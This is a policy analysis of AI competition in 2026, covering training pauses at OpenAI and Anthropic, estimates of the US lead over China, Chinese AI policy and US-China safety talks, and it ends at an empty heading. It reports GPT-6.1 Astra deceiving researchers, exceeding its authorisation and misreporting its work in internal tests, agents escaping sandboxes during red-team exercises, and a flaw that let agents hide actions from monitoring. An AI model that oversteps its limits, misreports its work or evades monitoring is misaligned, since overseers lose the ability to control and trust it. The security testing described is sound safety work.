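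Anthropic's original pledge may have been too weak to influence other developers. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a clause saying that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. A competitor that read this clause would have known that Anthropic's restraint might end as soon as it put the company at a disadvantage. But the clause also made the policy easier to adopt, since a company may not make a promise if it fears it can't change it later.

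Anthropic's explanation is good evidence that competition made it less willing to bind itself in advance, but weaker evidence about how carefully it trains its models, because a company can drop a promise and still act cautiously. Competition is also a more flattering reason to give than the cost of the safeguards or the difficulty of knowing when they are adequate. Anthropic complained about a lack of regulation too, which suggests that a rule binding every developer might have preserved some of the restraint that was lost under a voluntary pledge.

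### The pauses of July to September 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies began stopping some of their work. The table lists the main cases. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; announced on 18 August | Training resumed |
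| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments; announced on 31 August | Anthropic described a temporary pause |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
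| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then cancelled | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI gave the restart date for its largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's first response, immediately after the Hugging Face attack, was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters on some tasks that involved executing code. It later used the two-week pause to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to expand monitoring. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

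The August pause was partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It had a second cause besides the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. That capability threshold is voluntary, but it seems to have contributed to the decision.

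OpenAI was still thinking about its rivals. At the briefing on the pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI used the 11-day pause after the 20 September incident to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

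Outsiders still couldn't confirm that OpenAI had done enough. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several other weaknesses during an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, the two groups had not verified those fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

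The pauses show that a company in a close race can stop. This is consistent with the models, which predict only that developers will be less careful than they would be without rivals. The pauses don't test that prediction, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without rivals.

The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to stop. After the Hugging Face attack, a second serious breach could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits and stricter regulation. Anthropic was dealing with its own hacking incidents and had paused some training, so OpenAI lost less ground to its closest rival than if it had stopped alone. A pause before any accident, while competitors kept training, would have been much stronger evidence that companies can resist competitive pressure.

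### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that test, because OpenAI found the problems before it gave the model to customers. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

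OpenAI held back a more capable model while competing for business customers, which is evidence of caution. But customers don't want an AI system that exceeds its authority or misreports its work, so releasing the model could also have hurt OpenAI's business. The company was also still selling GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that month. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to outsiders but reliable and profitable for its customers, the case that most worries supporters of safety laws.

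OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October but scrapped it to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and OpenAI claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

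The timing could be a coincidence, or competition could have shortened the delay. To tell which, an outside evaluator would need the test results for both models and any record of the standard OpenAI's managers had set for releasing GPT-6.2. If they set that standard in September and the model met it, the rivalry with Anthropic probably did little harm in this case. If they lowered it as the listing approached, that would be much better evidence of declining caution than Anthropic's change to a written pledge.

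## How much of the American lead a slowdown would cost

OpenAI's delay in releasing an improved Astra gave Anthropic several weeks at most to catch up. If every American company slowed down, their Chinese rivals would gain the time instead. How much of the American lead would be lost depends on how long it is now and on how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

### How to measure a lead

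Researchers usually measure the American lead by taking China's best model and finding out when the US first had one as good. If a Chinese model from December matches an American one from May, the gap is seven months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. It matters more for a decision about slowing down, but it is a forecast, so most published figures are for the backward-looking gap.

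Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Some variation is unavoidable, because the gap grows until the next Chinese model comes out and then suddenly shrinks.

The gap is shorter in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares two Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones and puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as American models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly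 seven months older.

AISI warns against applying these results to other skills. The results also leave open whether Chinese models will soon match the unusually large advances in hacking that two American models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

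The measured size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that the gap nearly doubled when he used private tests instead of public ones. He suspects that Chinese developers train for the public tests, perhaps unwittingly. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's private tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, although DeepSeek had described its model as roughly equal to the newer GPT-5.4.

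Release dates also understate the American lead. According to an analysis ChinaTalk published in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The analysis adds two months to the lead to account for this, though that figure is the author's personal estimate.

The figures from late 2026 also differ. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models. Two months later, the same site's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. But that difference can't be converted directly into months,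 and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Released models, on a general index | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in private tests | 8 |
| Tveit Ihle, 2026, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
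| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight with closed models, by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Released models, plus the time American companies hold theirs back | About 9 |

Seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the American lead in general ability among released models. The lead in unreleased models is probably longer, and the lead in hacking may be shorter.

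### What 16 times the computing power is worth

The ChinaTalk analysis examines whether Chinese developers would also slow down if American companies did. It starts from the Institute for Progress's estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, the institute calculates that this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It thinks China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures.

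The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin and comes partly from experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, because Chinese developers can also learn which research methods worked, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data far more cheaply. The analysis calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider.

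Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If the Americans have R times as much computing power, their lead before any drafting is:

3.25 × log₂R months

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That fits the formula, because four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

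### Giving up half the computing power

If American companies halved the computing power they use for frontier development while Chinese companies changed nothing, R would fall from 16 to 8. The American lead before distillation would shrink by about three months, from 13 to 9.75. The table applies the same arithmetic to a larger cut and shows the results if distillation keeps recovering 6.5 months and if it always recovers half the lead.

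| Computing power the Americans keep | Lead before distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is probably closer to the truth for large cuts, because a follower that has nearly caught up has less to copy. Even so, the slowdown from halving computing power uses up only between a quarter and a half of the present lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

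This loss happens once, whereas a limit on the rate of progress would keep shrinking the lead for as long as it lasted. If American companies advanced at half speed and Chinese companies continued at full speed, a lead of 6.5 months would be gone after 13 months.

Companies could put their computing power to other uses during a slowdown. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous. Companies that crossed one would move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The American lead would shrink as much as if the chips were off, but the country would get the benefit of that work. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, are still unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

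### Holding back releases

A company that delays a release can keep improving its models internally. Suppose American companies are 6.5 months ahead and now release each model as soon as they finish it. A new rule makes them wait six months, but they keep building at the same speed. Chinese developers then have to learn from American models that are six months older, which could set them back by zero to six months.

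| Progress Chinese developers lose | Lead in released models | Lead in unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

In the bottom row, customers see no change in the gap, and the American lead in unreleased models nearly doubles. That would happen only if China lost almost everything it gains from distillation, which is unlikely while it can still learn from older models. But the American lead in unreleased models doesn't shrink in any row, so ChinaTalk thinks release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

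Defenders could have the length of the delay to prepare, in addition to the existing gap between closed and open-weight models, which AISI already treats as preparation time. If companies gave security firms early access during the six months, those firms could have up to a year before a Chinese open-weight model caught up. Early access also risks leaks, which would give Chinese developers a model to copy.

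American companies would lose some revenue. ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors, but its view is harder to believe for the case in the top row, where Chinese models would be only two weeks behind what Americans could buy. Chinese models are also much cheaper. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lower revenue would eventually leave American companies with less money for chips.

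### How reliable the conversion is

Other authors convert computing power into months differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, which works out to 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper end, halving American computing power would erase the whole lead that Epoch AI measures. The AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind an America with five times as much computing power, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. That is 1.3 to 2.6 months per doubling.

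The relationship is also loose for individual models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the models with the most training compute aren't always the best, and names Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. A government could therefore use the formula to compare policies, but it shouldn't expect an actual cut to shorten the lead by exactly three months.

Automated research could make the formula badly wrong. Epoch AI thinks companies with more computing power will be able to run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research, so the gap in capabilities could widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Suppose automation doubled the speed of American research while Chinese research continued at its old speed. After a year, the American lead would have grown from 6.5 months to 18.5. A ban on automated research would have kept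 the lead at 6.5 months, so the US would have given up a year of extra lead even though its existing lead hadn't shrunk. If Chinese companies then automated their research and doubled their speed while the American ban remained, they would catch up in 6.5 months.

Copying may reduce how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who goes faster when the boat does. If that comparison is right, much faster American research would also give China better models to learn from, unless American companies kept the results secret.

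### Whether American companies can stop the copying

American companies can deprive followers of training material without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, customers who collect outputs to train other models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers obtain, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

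Anthropic expects people to find ways around these protections. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell the conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, because customers can see which files an AI agent edits and which tests it runs, and Chinese developers can check the resulting code. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a distiller can target particular skills by choosing what to ask, so these developers can concentrate on coding. Coding is the most important skill for automated research and also matters for hacking.

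Limits on distillation and computing power already seem to be affecting two Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed sources who say that safeguards against distillation helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November 2026. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that stopping distillation affects updates to existing models sooner, while limits on computing power delay the next generation more.

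The delays support the claim that Chinese developers depend on American technology, but they don't show how much each restriction matters, because the chip rule and the new safeguards came close together. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company claims performs as well as models three or four times its size.

How much distillation has helped is uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed probably had very mixed effects, and notes that nobody knows how much copying went undetected. If distillation is worth only two or three months, the top half of the table on delayed releases is more realistic than the bottom half.

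### What Chinese developers can do for themselves

A follower can improve without copying by finding better methods. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less computing power will find them faster than rivals with more, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of it, developed the modern form of large language models and the first reasoning model.

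Epoch AI's evidence suggests that distillation lets a company match a stronger model with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained using R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. A follower also needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps advancing.

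Some Chinese developers think copying holds them back. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would rarely let the company pull ahead. DeepSeek has already invented methods that make models cheaper to run, and American companies can copy them.

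A long American delay might therefore help China in the end, if it forced Chinese companies to do research they had been able to skip, but they would still need the chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

### Why no lead may feel large enough

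Even a precise estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose might not persuade anyone to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she infers from their policies that they want the largest lead possible. If she is right, Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead would never result in a slowdown in practice.

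Qian thinks this happens because people mix other comparisons into the one about frontier models. Whenever China is behind on models, someone can point to its advantages in talent, electricity or data, or to its success in adopting AI. She argues that most of these advantages are exaggerated or have little effect on frontier progress:

- Talent: of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.
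- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips and memory.
- Data: Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, so companies in both countries train mostly on the same Western material. Recent gains come increasingly from specialised training data, which China's young data industry is less able to supply.

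Her evidence on electricity is persuasive, because a power station doesn't help a company that can't get chips. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The evidence on talent is weaker. Researchers who already had jobs in America in 2019 may behave differently from new graduates, and 80,000 Hours says more and more of the top researchers who studied in China are staying there.

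The concern that China will adopt AI faster than America is harder to dismiss if Jeffrey Ding is right that adopting a technology brings a country more power than inventing it. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept a lag of one or two years in models and try to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons faster. Developing American models faster would do little to prevent that, so this concern is a poor argument against a slowdown unless better models would also speed up American adoption.

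### The reply from people who fear losing the lead

People who want the largest possible lead can answer that a wide margin is a sensible precaution and not only a sign of anxiety, because a mistake could be very damaging and hard to reverse. Nobody knows how large an advantage in hacking would let one country break into another's banks or power grid at will. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that the victim might have no good response. It could hardly use nuclear weapons over emptied bank accounts, and it couldn't hack back if the attacker also had better defences.

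The American lead also looks narrowest in hacking. If the lead there is really four months and a slowdown uses up three, only a few weeks remain, and an unexpected Chinese advance could eliminate them. Automated research could make each month of lead more valuable. Noahpinion, like Anthropic, expects that a clear American lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety, so the lead could be useful even to people whose main aim is an agreement.

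This is a strong case against a long slowdown that only American companies observe, but a weaker one against a short slowdown or against delayed releases that leave the internal lead intact.

By the formula above, doubling China's computing power shortens the American lead by 3.25 months, exactly as much as halving America's. Someone who rejects a three-month slowdown because of China should therefore be equally reluctant to sell China enough chips to double its computing power. David Sacks said when he was the White House's AI adviser that "every month counts", but 80,000 Hours notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

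A government that wanted to slow down could answer Qian's question by setting a minimum lead in advance, for example four months, and letting companies speed up again if the gap fell below it. Evaluators would have to measure the gap with private tests and include unreleased American models. They would also need to average the results over several months, or a single Chinese release could end the slowdown.

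## What China is aiming for, and whether the two governments can agree

A minimum American lead in frontier models matters most if China is also trying to build AGI first. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, they would gain little from an American slowdown and could give up superintelligence without losing much. If they want AGI as much as American companies do, a slowdown is riskier, and an agreement would be harder to reach but more valuable.

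### AI as a tool for the economy

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its main AI policy, "AI Plus", in August 2025. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its numerical targets are for adoption. The policy aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no date for AGI and no capability target for Chinese models.

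The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for both full implementation of AI Plus and breakthroughs in core AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026). ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026) reports that the Communist Party's recommendations for the plan listed "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, alongside nuclear fusion and 6G as new drivers of growth. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) gives similarly practical examples, including driverless mining trucks and robotic arms in factories.

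Yang Jianlei set out the thinking behind this approach in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), a 2026 group of essays in the Party journal 红旗文稿. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production and writes that people want a technology that extends human abilities, not a second kind of mind. Yang lists China's strengths as its electricity supply, its complete range of industries, its data, the state's power to concentrate resources, and millions of manufacturers that can try AI out. Yang also admits that China still depends on foreign high-end training chips, and that its researchers have been better at following others than at finding new theories. Yang hopes that demand from industry will lead to better chips and methods, so that China doesn't have to copy the Western approach of piling up computing power.

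Xinhua reports that more than 30% of China's large industrial companies have adopted AI and that the country's core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, 40% more than a year earlier. On OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, Chinese models handled more text than any other country's for 29 weeks in a row. These figures show real demand, but Xinhua is a state news agency, and a factory could count as an adopter after one small trial. OpenRouter's data also leave out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. China's 90% target is still only a goal, and Qian warns that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

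### What Chinese companies want to build

Some Chinese developers have much larger aims. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and said the final goal was superintelligence that can improve itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Wu's speech is a clear exception to jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but haven't yet taken superintelligence seriously.

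ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a January discussion among leading Chinese researchers. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that China's main bottlenecks in building AGI were chip production, especially lithography machines, and software. He also thought that too few people in China were willing to take big risks. He said Chinese teams are confident they can reproduce a proven method within months, but they hesitate to work on problems like continual learning, which nobody knows can be solved.

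Company statements are also partly advertising. Zhipu is publicly traded and needs to attract investors, who may pay more for a company that promises self-training AI than for one that promises better factory software. Other executives describe a future closer to the one the government describes. Huang Xiaozhen of the developer MiniMax told ECNS that AI would become "like water, electricity or coal".

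### Whether the two countries are in the same race

Colin Kahl, who ran defence policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues that American companies are trying to build AGI first, while China concentrates on spreading useful AI through its economy. If he is right, the United States could build AGI first and still lose economic ground to China.

AI Plus fits this argument well. The strongest objection is that a government can pursue both aims, and the five-year plan's goals include core breakthroughs as well as adoption. The aims also overlap, because a system that could do most of the work in a Chinese factory and its offices would be close to AGI on an economic definition. China's shortage of chips could also explain its emphasis on adoption. A country that can't win at the frontier for now has good reason to compete elsewhere, and might change course if it got more chips.

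Official documents don't make clear whether China is aiming for AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot.

How China divides its scarce chips would be better evidence. If it had enough for either one very large training run or running existing models in 10,000 factories, a government that wanted adoption would choose the factories, and one racing for AGI would choose the training run. Outsiders can't see most of these decisions, but a state programme that gathered the best chips from several companies in one place would be hard to explain as part of AI Plus.

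China might also restrain its own companies. A New York Times opinion article in November predicted that Beijing would become alarmed by AI and restrict it, and argued that Americans worried about losing their lead should therefore be patient. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* called this fiction and said China's progress already comes with robust safety measures. Neither article gives much evidence about what Chinese leaders would do after a serious accident, so it would be risky for the United States to slow down in the expectation of a Chinese crackdown.

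### How Chinese officials write about loss of control

Chinese guidance on AI has covered loss of control since at least September 2024, when a national standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warns that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidelines, with no penalties for companies that ignore them.

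In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which it asks countries to cooperate on testing and safety. The plan also gives a lot of space to data, infrastructure and help for developing countries, but it doesn't propose limits on training frontier models.

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, the website of *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an explanation for general readers, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may get out of control?") (钟言, 2026). It compares OpenAI's agents to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The article quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. It concludes that more and more people consider the risk real, blames America's market-led approach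 for the incident, and insists that refusing to develop AI must never be the answer.

President Xi Jinping had made the same combination official a week earlier, when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the speech, says that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. The commentary offers little support for slowing AI down.

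An article in *Qiushi* went further on 16 November. 青原 (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

The journal's rank makes this important. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others read it as the journal's own view and see no change in policy. Some Chinese readers also read the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which needn't involve AI that improves itself.

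The text supports a cautious reading of the warning about survival. The author quotes Xi for the policy recommendations but not for this warning, which takes up one sentence in a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author complains that a few rich countries have 87% of the world's large models, and that "certain countries" have destroyed trust with repeated export controls, making it hard to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessments. A Chinese diplomat could therefore use the same article to ask for safety talks and to demand an end to the chip controls.

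Other officials have played down the risk of extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a 13 September essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that doesn't mention extinction. Chen's first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and his second was cyber threats. The next day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering" when a reporter asked about the American debate on slowing down AI.

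Chinese commentators also distrust the motives behind that debate. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes several experts who think Amodei and the politicians who oppose him both want to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wants its rivals to. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's plan to pace frontier AI development includes tighter limits on chips for China. But Ma's prediction was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefly paused some training that summer.

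### What the two governments have agreed

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, which set no limits. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Actualno's *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети* cites a New York Times report that formal talks on the subject never followed.

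When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a separate channel for communicating about incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

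The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials might suspect the US government, and a quick message that the attack was an accident could prevent retaliation. But the message would help only if Beijing believed it and Washington knew in time what had happened. It is doubtful that Washington would know in time, because the Hugging Face attack was slow to trace. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

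Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At a press conference the next day, Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs quotes him. He also promised to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, but admitted he hadn't yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. His remarks are therefore weak evidence of settled policy.

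Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), used broader wording, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

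| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Both countries agreed to set one up | The same |
| Talks on AI, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| The term "super intelligence", September | Both leaders agreed to use it | China valued Washington's use of it |
| Safety, November | "Joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI |
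| Human control, November | A person must take part in major military operations | AI in general must stay under human control |

The Chinese versions of the September items come from The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) and from a Reuters report on the summit. Neither government has announced a signed AI agreement from either meeting. The channel and the dialogue are joint commitments to talk, while the evidence for the military promise comes mainly from Bessent's account. That promise would be hard to apply because it doesn't define a "major" operation, and a commander who spends two seconds approving a list of targets would count as "involved".

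The governments also disagree about where to make rules. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The two positions are consistent if he wants a bilateral deal. Xi prefers multilateral bodies. In 2025 he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set governance rules (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*), and it has since opened in Shanghai. A pledge both men accept would probably have to begin outside that organisation.

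Further progress depends on the rest of the US-China relationship. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk, because Chinese officials see the US administration as divided and don't know whom to talk to. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to worsen when the new Congress meets in January.

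The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit is unlikely to produce global AI rules, given Trump's speech in Shenzhen. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, also reported in July that the United States had already removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda. The two governments could more realistically agree on a date for the first use of the incident channel and a list of what to report through it.

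### What a real limit would need

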